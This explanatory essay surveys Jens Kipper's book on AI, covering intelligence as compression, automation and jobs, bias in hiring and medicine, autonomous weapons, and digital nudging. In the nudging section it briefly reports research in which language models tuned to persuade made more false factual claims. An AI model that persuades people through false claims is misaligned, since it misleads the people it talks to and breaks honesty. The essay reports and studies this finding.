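# Jens Kipper on the near-term social effects of AI: work, autonomy and ethics

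## The book, its author and its account of intelligence

Jens Kipper is a philosopher at the University of Rochester who works on language, the mind and artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2020 he published a short book in German, *Künstliche Intelligenz – Fluch oder Segen?* ("Artificial Intelligence: Curse or Blessing?"), about what AI can do and how it will affect society. He has also written papers and chapters on what intelligence is, the ethics of self-driving cars, and whether digital nudges, which steer people's choices by how they present options, threaten people's freedom.

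Kipper received his doctorate from Cologne in 2012, later joined the faculty at Bielefeld, and had just arrived in Rochester when he gave the interview in the University of Rochester's *‘Filtering the patterns that matter to us’* (2019). Much of his work up to then concerned a theory of meaning called two-dimensional semantics, which he connected to machines with the example of a self-driving car. The car receives GPS coordinates, which are the same from any point of view, but it also needs to know how far away the next car is, which depends on its own position. It has to combine the two kinds of information. Kipper also has a background in applied ethics and co-wrote a German textbook on research ethics in 2010, but he noted that he is not a computer scientist. His course on the philosophy of AI at Rochester drew students of computer science, engineering and economics as well as philosophy,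 and they discussed the future of jobs, privacy and bias.

Kipper's book belongs to a series called *#philosophieorientiert* from the publisher J.B. Metzler, and it addresses general readers. It has 95 pages, with a glossary at the back, and eight chapters:

1. Introduction
2. What AI is, how it works and what it can do
3. Risks and opportunities, values and distortions
4. The end of work and its consequences
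5. Superintelligence and value harmony
6. The digitization of the mind and the future of humanity
7. Conclusion
8. Results and lessons

According to the publisher's description, Kipper argues that the development of AI will lead to large social upheavals, then explains what determines whether they will be welcome and how people can steer them. The description mentions weapons, medicine, science and working life as areas that will change. So his answer to the question in the title is that whether AI is a curse or a blessing depends on what people do. This account of the book is based on its table of contents, the publisher's description and the abstracts of its first two chapters; the arguments come from Kipper's papers, his other chapters and his interviews.

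The book starts from machines that were already in use. In the introduction (*Einleitung*), Kipper (2020) points to navigation systems, assistance systems in cars, aircraft and ships, and the household robots and thermostats in millions of homes. The list shows the book's age, since each of these devices does one job, mostly out of sight, and ChatGPT came out more than two years later.

### What makes an intelligence artificial

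In the second chapter, *Was KI ist, wie sie funktioniert und was sie kann*, Kipper (2020) considers the difference between artificial and natural intelligence fairly easy to state. Natural intelligence covers the intelligent life forms that arose through natural processes, above all natural selection. An AI is an intelligent system that was created rather than arising in this way. Its creator may be a natural intelligence, such as a human being, or another AI.

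That last possibility means that a system can count as an AI even if no human worked on its final design. The definition also doesn't restrict what an AI is made of or how broad its abilities are. It covers a program that only plays chess as well as a system that could do everything a person can. As worded, it would even cover a living organism, if someone built it in a laboratory and it turned out to be intelligent. Some cases are unclear. Engineers sometimes let programs vary and compete, much as animals do in evolution, and sheepdogs are partly the product of generations of breeding by shepherds. Whether anyone "created" these programs or dogs is partly a matter of degree, though the answer probably matters little.

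The definition does not include resemblance to people, the ability to learn or consciousness. It also does not explain the word "intelligent", which is the larger gap. A thermostat, for example, is clearly an artefact, but readers cannot tell from the definition whether it is intelligent.

### Intuition and the lookup table

In *Intuition, intelligence, data compression*, published in the journal *Synthese* online in 2019 and in print in 2021, Kipper (2021) argues that data compression is a necessary condition for intelligence. He reaches this conclusion through a puzzle about board games. He treats board games as a model case of problem solving and computer programs as a model of human cognition.

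A program for chess or Go has two basic components. The value function gives a numerical estimate of how good a position is for one of the players. The search function runs through the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth. Usually, the value function scores the positions where the search stops, and the program works backwards from those scores, assuming that it will pick the highest on its own turns and its opponent will pick the lowest. Each component can partly replace the other. If the search could follow every line to the end of the game, the program would not need estimates, because the rules determine the result. With a perfect value function, it would only need to look one move ahead and pick the move with the best score.

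Human players have something like both. They calculate variations, and they also judge that White is better in a position before they have calculated anything. Kipper holds that value functions play the same role as this kind of intuition and work in essentially the same way.

A lookup table stores a value for each position and returns it without any reasoning. An ordinary value function also returns a value without reasoning, and Kipper concludes that using one is just a simpler and less accurate form of relying on a table. This raises a problem, because people do not usually think that reading an answer off a table takes intelligence, but they do regard a master's intuition as a mark of it. A procedure that takes no intelligence then seems to become intelligent when someone does it less well.

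To avoid this problem, Kipper argues that intelligence requires something related to data compression as well as accuracy. This allows a perfectly accurate table to be unintelligent and intuition to be highly intelligent despite its mistakes.

Compression here has its ordinary technical sense. In the Rochester interview Kipper used the example of shrinking a photograph so that it takes up less storage space. The effect on games is easiest to see in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which is small enough for a complete table. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and only 5,478 of those can come up in play. Two bits are enough to record a win, a draw or a loss, so a table with a slot for every arrangement fits into about five kilobytes. A machine that follows the table never loses, but the table doesn't record what the positions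 have in common. It has separate entries for a cross in the top left corner and a cross in the top right, although the second position is a rotation of the first. A child who has noticed that corners are alike, and that one must block two in a row, has much less to remember and plays nearly as well.

Nobody could build such a table for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, far more than all the storage in the world could hold. Beginners learn instead that a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Subtracting one side's total from the other's is a value function that uses only five numbers but scores every position, including those that have never occurred. It is often wrong. A player who is a queen ahead may be one move from being checkmated, for example, so programs also need search. Modern programs replace the five numbers with a neural network that has millions,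 which is still far fewer than the number of positions.

One can make the contrast exact with a formula from information theory, which Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use for a related purpose. Write L for the length of a description in bits, D for the data and M for a model of the data. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D).

The first term is the space needed to store the model, and the second is the space needed to store whatever the model fails to predict. A plain table has no model, so the second term covers everything and no space is saved. Adding the piece values increases the first term from nothing to a few bytes and reduces the second to a list of corrections for the positions where counting pieces misleads. For chess, this list would still be impractically long. A player who keeps the model without the corrections has something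 that looks a lot like intuition, in that it takes little space to store and applies to every position but is sometimes wrong.

Kipper's second reason for the condition is empirical. Every system that solves complex problems with limited resources needs to compress data, and this includes every cognitive system. In the interview he gave the example of the senses, which deliver far more each second than anyone can attend to. He also used the need for compression to explain why a computer could beat the world chess champion in 1997 while computers still struggled to recognize faces, which small children do without effort. A face has a great many features, and the difficulty lies in picking out the right ones.

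The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that passes for an intelligent speaker because it stores a suitable response for every possible conversation up to a certain length. Choi (2026) calculates in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, the machine's lookup table would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and need about 10⁴⁰³ bits. The observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so any machine that actually holds a conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

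This supports Kipper's empirical claim, but it also makes the condition somewhat less useful. If every real system that solves hard problems compresses, the condition will exclude few of the systems that people argue about. It will mainly exclude systems that solve small problems, like noughts and crosses, and imaginary machines. That may be enough, since the paradox was about a principle.

The idea of using compression to rule out tables is older than the paper. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, reports a 1990s proposal to extend the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, by requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject as well. Choi goes further than Kipper and bases a whole definition on a similar idea. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length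 of its description. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each and scores roughly 0.01, while a hundred-by-hundred table scores about 0.0002. The rule for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its score grows without limit, and Choi reserves the word "knowing" for systems of this kind. Kipper makes the more modest claim that intelligence requires compression, and he allows that a system may compress without being intelligent.

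### A zipped table

Kipper needs that modesty because the program that makes a .zip file compresses text very well and understands none of it. Queloz and Beckmann discuss this case and that of a stenographer who copies the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into shorthand. The shorthand shortens the records, as Kepler's three laws did, but the stenographer learns nothing about the sky.

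As it stands, this is no objection to Kipper, because he does not say that compression is sufficient. It becomes an objection when applied to the chess example. Complete tables exist for chess endings with seven pieces or fewer. They cover about 424 trillion positions, and their makers compressed them into about 18 terabytes. That is roughly a third of a bit per position, where a bare record of win, draw or loss would take more than one and a half bits. It is hard to believe that a program that consults these tables is more intelligent than one that consults the same tables uncompressed. Yet the compressed tables and the master's intuition both meet the condition, so it does not explain the difference between them, as it was supposed to.

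Queloz and Beckmann's reply to the zip case suggests how to repair this. They hold that all compression exploits some structure, and that one should ask which. Shorthand exploits regularities in the notation, while Kepler's laws exploit regularities in how planets move, so only the laws help predict where Venus will be next month. The same test separates the two ways of playing chess. The zipped table has no entry for an ending with eight pieces and doesn't help to produce one, whereas the piece values apply there immediately. Kipper's remark in the interview that people are good at "filtering the patterns that matter to us" points in this direction. On this reading, compression is a sign of what matters, which is a grasp of patterns that carry over to new cases. Compression would still be a necessary condition, but the account would need a further one.

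### Intelligence without consciousness

Kipper makes this argument without mentioning experience. To find out whether a chess program meets the condition, one compares the size of its value function with the number of positions it covers, and the result is the same whether or not the program feels anything. Kipper can therefore take machine intelligence seriously without showing that machines have an inner life. He only has to show that they do what human intuition does, in essentially the same way, and then whatever makes the intuition intelligent is also a reason to call the machine intelligent. The comparison with intuition is the weak point, because someone who thinks that the feeling of seeing a good move is part of intuition will say that the value function captures only the useful part.

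Maguire, Mulhall and colleagues (2015) go further in *Compressionism*, proposing that compression is the mechanism behind consciousness as well as intelligence. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) makes the more cautious claim that compression is necessary for minds and consciousness but clearly not sufficient. Kipper's thesis concerns only intelligence, and Choi also sets consciousness aside as a separate question. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for most of the social questions in the book, since a program can take over a translator's work without being conscious. Consciousness becomes hard to avoid once the subject is a digitized mind.

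## Automation and the end of work

The title of the fourth chapter of Kipper's book, "The end of work and its consequences", raises the questions of whether AI will end paid work and what would happen to people if it did. Other writers have answered both at length, and Kipper may not agree with any of them.

The idea is much older than AI. The German book *Das knappe Gut Arbeit* traces it to Karl Marx, who speculated about fully automated factories in his notes for *Capital*, and to John Maynard Keynes, who predicted technological unemployment in the 1930s. The philosopher Richard David Precht goes back further. Precht (2022), in *Freiheit für alle*, opens with Aristotle's remark about tools that could do their work on command. In its present form the argument goes like this:

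1. Machines will come to do nearly every task more cheaply than people can.
2. When new tasks appear, machines will do those more cheaply too.
3. So employers will have less and less reason to pay people, and paid work will shrink or end.

In Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, the computer scientist says that truly human-level AI would automate all physical and cognitive jobs. He expects accountants to be replaced early and plumbers late, because every pipe is different. Kromp and Gulnerits (2025), in *99 %*, report his warning that AI and robots could replace 99% of jobs within a few years, partly because an employer can get a model for twenty dollars or for free.

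Most of the disagreement is about whether machines will take over new tasks as well as old ones. For two centuries, people have moved on to other work as machines took over their tasks. But those machines were specialized, so a loom could not be used for the jobs that opened up elsewhere. An AI that learns new tasks as readily as people do could do the work in every new occupation too.

### Why people might still find work, and at what wage

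Even then it would not follow that people have nothing to do. Economists have a standard reason for this, called comparative advantage, which they first worked out for trade between countries. Suppose that a machine is better than a person at both of the tasks that customers will pay for:

| Output in one hour | Pages translated | Contracts checked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

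Suppose customers want ten contracts checked. A machine can check them in an hour while ten people translate ten pages. If the ten people check the contracts instead, the machine can translate a hundred pages in that hour. The customers get the same ten contracts and ninety more pages, so it is worth hiring the people even though the machine checks contracts ten times as fast as one person.

The example also gives an upper limit for the wage. If a translated page sells for €1, an hour of machine time is worth €100. Checking one contract takes the machine six minutes, which costs €10 in lost translation. A customer will therefore pay a person up to €10 for the same check, and no more. In general, if an hour of machine time costs r, and a person does h units of a task in the time a machine does m, then

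highest possible wage = r × h/m,

taken for the task in which h/m is largest. Here that is contract checking, where the ratio is 1/10 rather than 1/100.

This limit falls when machine time gets cheaper. Suppose companies build more machines until an hour costs €20. A page of translation then costs 20 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than €2 to check a contract. An hour's wage still buys ten pages of translation. But rent and food depend on land, and they need not get cheaper when translation does. Wages can therefore fall below the cost of living, just as the value of horses' work fell below the cost of their feed after the tractor arrived. Someone who needs €64 a day to live could earn €80 in eight hours at the old wage, and now earns €16.

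As long as machine time is scarce, there is always something worth giving people to do, so the argument fails as a claim about tasks. It may still be right about jobs that people can live on. A minimum wage of €12 would rule out the contract checking, and the effect would look just like the end of work. The limit does not apply where customers want a human being, as many do at a concert, though it is hard to say how many jobs that would support.

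### What robots did to German jobs

When Kipper's book appeared, the German debate was mostly about forecasts. In the best-known one, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that technology could replace 47% of employees in the United States within 10 to 20 years. Giering (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeit*, reports that the same method gave about 42% for Germany, while studies of the separate tasks within each job gave 12% or 15%. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine that does some of them leaves the job in place. Giering found this approach more convincing, but he also assumed that AI would remain "weak", with each system solving particular problems in a limited area. The lower figures are much less reassuring if a system can do most of the tasks in an office.

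Forecasts of this kind cover only what machines could replace. In *Arbeitsmarkteffekte der Automatisierung*, the labour economists de Pinto and Zierahn-Weilage review studies, published up to 2022, of what machines did replace. They conclude that the end of work will probably remain a "utopia", an idea that never comes true. Their main evidence is a study of industrial robots in Germany between 1994 and 2014, when the number of robots per thousand workers rose from two to almost eight with no effect on total employment.

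Each robot displaced about two full-time manufacturing jobs, or 275,000 in all, but total employment stayed level because a similar number of jobs appeared elsewhere, mainly in services that firms buy, such as IT, cleaning and security. De Pinto and Zierahn-Weilage describe how this can happen. Automation makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more of them and firms need more workers to meet the demand. Technology also creates new occupations. And some workers change what they do. When cash machines arrived, for example, bank clerks spent more of their time advising customers.

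The factories hired fewer new workers but did not dismiss existing ones, whose jobs became more secure. The loss fell on young people who would otherwise have started there, and who are not included in any count of dismissals.

Results from other places vary. Robots reduced total employment in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, whereas a study of 238 European regions from 1999 to 2010, which covered new technology in general, found that employment rose. All of these studies concern machines that left a great deal for people to do. A welding robot cannot guard a building or run a computer network, so jobs like these could replace the ones lost to it. It is disputed whether AI will leave as much for people to do, and the German record can't settle the question. De Pinto and Zierahn-Weilage expect the same processes to operate with AI software, but add that one can only measure their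 relative size afterwards.

### Programmers in 2026

Programming offers some early evidence, because AI already writes much of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, or proposed changes to its code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as created by AI.

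AI probably does not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared the change in developers' output after they took up the tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because more productive people use AI more. Spending on the main tool reached $856 per developer per month, high for software but far below a programmer's salary.

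The change in code review bears more directly on the argument. There was more code to check, and the load on each reviewer doubled. AI took over much of the checking at this company, although checking AI's work is the sort of new task that people are supposed to move into. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers later had to reverse changes stayed flat, so the company had no obvious reason to go back.

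The company does not seem to have needed fewer programmers so far. Its total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number per active developer grew 2.09-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of these additional people may have been managers who had written little code before, rather than new staff. The figures also come from a single company that gave its developers unlimited access to the tools.

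In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But the developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches.

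Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still carry out. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other: at zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, and the higher it is, the more nearly they are interchangeable. A textbook formula gives a feeling for how low 0.25 is. Write A for AI effort, H for human effort and Y for output, and give the two inputs equal weight. Then

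Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If every quantity starts at 1 and H stays fixed, raising A by 180%, to 2.8, increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI would increase it by no more than 26%. People's pay more than doubles if it follows what an extra hour of their work adds. The contract example had the opposite result because the machine there could do both tasks, whereas here it cannot do the human part. The estimate describes the tools of a particular period, though, and code review at He's company went from mostly human to mostly automated in under a year.

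Cheaper production can create jobs only if customers buy more. But in four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones. If demand for software does not grow, higher productivity means that fewer programmers can meet it.

Both studies measure output rather than employment, and programmers are a small part of the workforce. The historian Matthieu Leimgruber, discussing work in general, observed in 2025 that AI had not yet taken people's jobs as many had predicted. Gull quotes him in *AI Shifts Power* as saying that people work "only marginally less than 50 years ago". This is evidence against the idea that mass unemployment has already begun, but it is little help in predicting employment in 2035, since employment could remain steady for years while the remaining human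 steps disappear one by one.

### How soon experts expect it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for something close to the argument's starting point. In April and May 2026, the institute asked about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median date of 2047.

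These dates forecast something narrower than the end of work. The definition leaves out plumbers, nurses and anyone else whose work is mainly physical. It also allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker, and at that price most employers would keep their staff. However, the panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take an expert between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached that success rate on tasks of three hours and six minutes.

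### Income, ownership and purpose

Lost income is the easiest consequence of job loss to remedy, at least in principle. Precht wants an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The Swiss ethicist Peter Kirchschläger prefers a conditional one and, in Die Furche's *Interview With Peter G. Kirchschlaeger* (2026), combines it with new taxes. A state that now relies heavily on taxing wages would have to find the money elsewhere.

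In the contract example, the price of machine time fell from €100 an hour to €20. If machine hours grew twentyfold in the same period, the machine owners' total receipts would quadruple while wages fell by four fifths. A basic income would pass on some of this money but leave ownership unchanged. Its recipients would depend on the owners and the government continuing to agree to it, and they could no longer go on strike. Giving the public shares in the machines would deal with the inequality more directly.

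Money does not replace the purpose and standing that people get from a job. An essay in Life & Letters (2026) discusses whether automating work would permanently reduce the value of human life, and cites two heads of AI companies who think it would not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that future jobs may look "fake" to us, as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but will feel important to the people who do them. Altman assumes that people will still have jobs, so he does not address how to live without work. Amodei does consider the loss of an activity that seemed to give life meaning, but the people who gave up hunting took up farming and trades, and others still needed what they produced.

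Losing work may also affect purpose and standing differently. Standing depends partly on comparison with others, so being out of work is humiliating when most people have jobs and would probably be less so if hardly anyone did. For standing, a long period in which half the population works could therefore be worse than the end of work itself. Purpose doesn't depend on comparison in the same way. Many retired people find plenty to do, which is some reason for hope, although most of them had a working life first.

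## Biased algorithms, autonomous machines and digital nudging

AI also affects people who keep their jobs, because companies, hospitals and armies use it to make decisions about them. The third chapter of Kipper's book is titled "Risks and opportunities, values and distortions", and the German word for distortions, *Verzerrungen*, is also the usual word for biases. In his 2019 interview with the University of Rochester, Kipper called bias "a big issue". He said that people expect machines to be neutral, but a neural network needs a lot of data, and data from a society with racial and gender biases will reflect those biases. The network then repeats them in its judgments, perhaps without anyone noticing.

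### How a program learns a bias

For example, suppose a company wants a program to select job applicants. Its managers have hired 400 of 500 suitable men but only 200 of 500 suitable women. Engineers use the records of these decisions to train a program that estimates how likely a manager would have been to hire each applicant. The estimate is 80% for a suitable man and 40% for a suitable woman. If the company then accepts everyone above 50%, it will take all the suitable men and none of the women, a stronger bias than the managers showed.

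Deleting the applicants' sex from the records can leave the bias in place. Suppose that 10% of the men and 60% of the women have had a career break, and that the managers ignored these breaks. They still hired only 46% of the people with a break, compared with 68% of those without one, because most of the people with a break were women. A program given data on career breaks but not sex will therefore reject everyone who has had a break.

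| Who selects | Men accepted (of 500) | Women accepted (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 400 | 200 |
| Program that sees sex | 500 | 0 |
| Program that sees career breaks instead | 450 | 200 |

The women do no better than they did under the managers, and the men do better.

The company might not notice the bias, because engineers usually test a program like this by comparing its answers with past decisions, which treats the managers' decisions as correct. The program that uses applicants' sex matches the managers' decisions in 700 of the 1,000 cases, and no other rule using the same information could match more of them. The company also cannot find out how the rejected women would have done, since they never worked there. If it adds the program's decisions on another 1,000 such applicants to its records, the hiring rate for suitable women in those records falls from 40% to 20%, and the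 next version of the program is trained on them.

### Medical decisions

Bias can also arise without any prejudiced decision. In 2020 the magazine *Orthopedics Today* published *What ethical limitations are associated with artificial intelligence?*, with answers from Kipper and the anaesthesiologist Patrick Tighe. Kipper pointed out that women and ethnic minorities are often underrepresented in the medical data used to train AI, so it is likely to make systematic mistakes about them.

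A blood test might indicate a disease above a value of 10 in men but above 8 in women, with one patient in five of either sex falling between the two values. If engineers train a program with a single cut-off on 900 men and 100 women, a cut-off of 8 would give 180 healthy men a wrong diagnosis, whereas a cut-off of 10 would miss only 20 sick women. Training would therefore produce a cut-off of 10, which gives the correct result for 98% of the patients but misdiagnoses one woman in five.

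Kipper adds that a bias can do immense harm because one algorithm can decide any number of cases. A doctor who made this mistake and saw 500 women a year would misjudge 100 of them, but a program that hospitals used on a million women would misjudge 200,000.

He also thinks that bias is harder to find and remove when nobody understands how an AI reaches its decisions. More powerful systems will probably be more complex, so he doubts that research on "explainable AI" will solve this problem permanently. But people can also find some biases without an explanation. In the blood test example, someone could count the mistakes for men and women separately, because it eventually becomes clear who has the disease. The hiring company can't do this for the people it turned away, because it never learns whether rejecting them was right. Explanations matter most in cases like this.

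Human judgment is also flawed and often biased, and Kipper thinks it could be highly beneficial for AI to assist it or sometimes even replace it. Whether AI is beneficial in medical practice depends on how a program's mistakes compare with a doctor's. *Artificial Intelligence and Orthopaedics* (Myers, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020), an introduction for surgeons that Kipper co-wrote, describes uses in reading images, predicting risks and setting payments for individual patients, but leaves open whether AI is clinically superior to traditional statistics and decision-making.

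Evidence in this field is still thin. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (Yapıcı, 2026) reviews 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics, most of them retrospective studies of medical images. Such studies run a program on stored cases, and if those cases include few women or members of minorities, the test data has the same gap as the training data. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) now lists algorithmic bias among the risks of AI and wants algorithms to be explainable. *Bioethical Considerations of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Orthopedic Settings* (Kiwinda, Kocher and colleagues, 2025) also recommends evaluating a system throughout its life, which would catch some biases that appear only in use.

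### Cars and weapons

A doctor can usually overrule a diagnostic program, but an autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Kipper's chapter "The Ethics of Self-Driving Cars" appeared in a 2022 collection on ethics and technology. His point about combining two kinds of information also matters for safety. A car with a perfect map can still misjudge its own position, and an error of two metres may put it in the oncoming lane.

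At 50 kilometres an hour, a self-driving car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a passenger might need to look up and take the wheel. People therefore control such a car mainly through decisions that engineers made long before the journey, such as how much distance it keeps and how readily it brakes. A human driver might never think about these things, but engineers have to settle them for every car that runs the software. As with the diagnostic program, one bad decision then affects many cases.

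Kipper's book also covers weapons, according to its publisher. The security policy researchers Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) define autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage a target without human intervention. A system that proposes targets for a person to approve falls outside this definition, but approving targets may give that person little control.

Maven is an AI-enabled military system from the American company Palantir. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, it helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

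Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

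So it is unclear how much AI contributed to the deaths. Even if a person made the final decision, that person may have had little control. If a record still lists a building as military after it has become a school, someone who checks a proposed target against that record will approve it. Reviewers need newer information than the system has, and enough time to use it. One person reviewing a thousand targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, but with 21 reviewers on duty at all times, each target could get half an hour. Careful checking is therefore possible at this pace if the military assigns enough people and they can see the information they need.

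### Two defences of nudging

In all of these cases a machine decides or acts, and the worry is that people cannot control it. Kipper has also written two papers on nudges and people's control over their own actions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed nudges as a way for governments to improve people's decisions without coercion. As Barton and Grüne-Yanoff explain in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, a nudge leaves every option available and hardly changes people's economic incentives. Thaler and Sunstein also require it to be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, a government might count everyone as an organ donor unless they object.

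Thaler and Sunstein argue that nudges can have only minor effects on autonomy and freedom. In *Irresistible Nudges, Inevitable Nudges, and the Freedom to Choose* (2021), Kipper rejects two of their arguments.

A nudge can be easy to avoid and still work on nearly everyone. If a cafeteria puts the fruit at the front and the cake at the back, anyone who wants cake can walk a few steps further. But this shows only that the cake is available. To resist the arrangement, a customer must also have some reason to think about it, and most people don't notice where the fruit is.

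Thaler and Sunstein could reply that an influence this strong is not a nudge, since they define nudges as easy to avoid. But then their argument succeeds only by definition. It does not show whether people can easily resist the techniques that governments and companies actually use, which are the ones that might threaten their freedom.

Their other argument is that nudges are inevitable. Sunstein points out that every shop has a design and every menu has an order. Viewers are more likely to choose a television station numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150, although changing channels takes almost no effort. If people face such influences anyway, the argument goes, a government that nudges them makes no relevant difference to their freedom.

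The premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion does not follow. Some noise is inevitable in a city too, but a new airport still adds to it. A website must list its products in some order, but it could list them alphabetically instead of working out which order will make a particular visitor spend the most. Accidental influences also push people in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas a designer can make every influence push the same way.

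Sunstein's point is stronger for a single default. The law has to treat people who have said nothing about organ donation either as donors or as non-donors, so it may as well choose the better rule. This doesn't justify adding nudges where nobody needs them.

### Why scale matters

Kipper holds that nudges affect autonomy and freedom to different degrees. He asks what happens when information technology makes them highly effective, individualized and prevalent, which he calls "large-scale nudging" in his chapter *Nudging and Freedom* (2023). He argues that digital environments are ideally suited to such nudging and that it could compromise people's freedom by undermining control over their actions.

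Digital environments suit nudging because an app can show each user a different screen, record what the user does and try something else the next day, whereas a cafeteria has one counter for everybody. The company can keep whatever works without knowing why it works. Braganza and Schultz (2026) note that digital technologies keep revealing new ways to influence behaviour and beliefs, and that this is reviving old debates about free will.

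Individualization could make nudges much stronger. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied trials by two large American "nudge units", which design nudges for government agencies. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by only 1.4 percentage points. But a small average effect can include strong effects on some groups. Suppose there are ten equally large groups, each responsive to a different kind of message. If the right message changes the decisions of 14% of a group and the wrong message changes none, then sending everyone the same message changes 1.4% of all decisions, while sending each group its own message changes 14%.

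A simple model connects this to control. Let e be the share of a person's nudged choices that the nudges determine, with the person's own preferences determining the rest. If the person faces 100 nudged choices a day, the nudges determine one or two of them at e = 0.014, 14 at e = 0.14, and 90 at e = 0.9. In every case, all the options remain open and choosing differently takes one click. But at e = 0.9, the person's choices depend mostly on what the company wants, and would usually change if the company wanted the opposite. In a reasonable sense, the person has then lost control, even if no one ever forced them to do anything.

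Prevalence also matters in the model, because a nudge that works nine times out of ten but occurs once a year affects very little of a person's life.

### How well AI persuades

Nobody has shown that AI can reach anything close to e = 0.9. The best recent evidence is about persuasion through conversation, and it is mixed on whether individualization helps much. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or the AI model GPT-4. When GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

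Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models. Personalization added very little. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and telling it which strategy to use increased the effect by up to 27%. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The more persuasive models made more factual claims in conversation, and more of those claims were false.

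The tenfold gain in the example above is therefore probably far too high for political arguments. But the experiments used only limited information about each person, whereas a company that recommends videos may have recorded thousands of a user's choices. The models tested are also well over a year old, and current ones may be more persuasive.

It is also doubtful whether persuasion of this kind undermines control. Someone who changes their mind because of a true and relevant fact is reasoning as they should, even if a machine supplied the fact. False claims are different, because people who reason well from them still end up where the persuader wants. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* describes the related worry that being nudged undermines a person's ability to reason well. Some philosophers reply that a good nudge gives people a reason. If a pension plan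 is the default, for example, people have reason to think that someone informed has recommended it. This reply works less well for individualized nudges. If an app displays an option because the user is likely to click on it, the display is no evidence that the option is good.

### Nudges that protect people, and possible remedies

The best way to defend nudging is to accept that it involves power and ask who should have it. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) considers the objection that nudges allow some people to impose their will on others. He replies that governments can avoid this if their nudging is transparent and under democratic control, and that such nudging can also protect people from the nudges of private companies. If governments stopped nudging, companies would continue, and citizens would have one less defence against them.

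This is a good reply to the view that all nudging by governments is wrong. It is less effective against Kipper's worry about scale, because individualization makes transparency difficult. Anyone can look at a cafeteria counter and complain about it, but when millions of people each see a different screen, no voter or journalist sees more than a few. People also learn very little from the general rule if it is published ("the system shows what is most likely to work").

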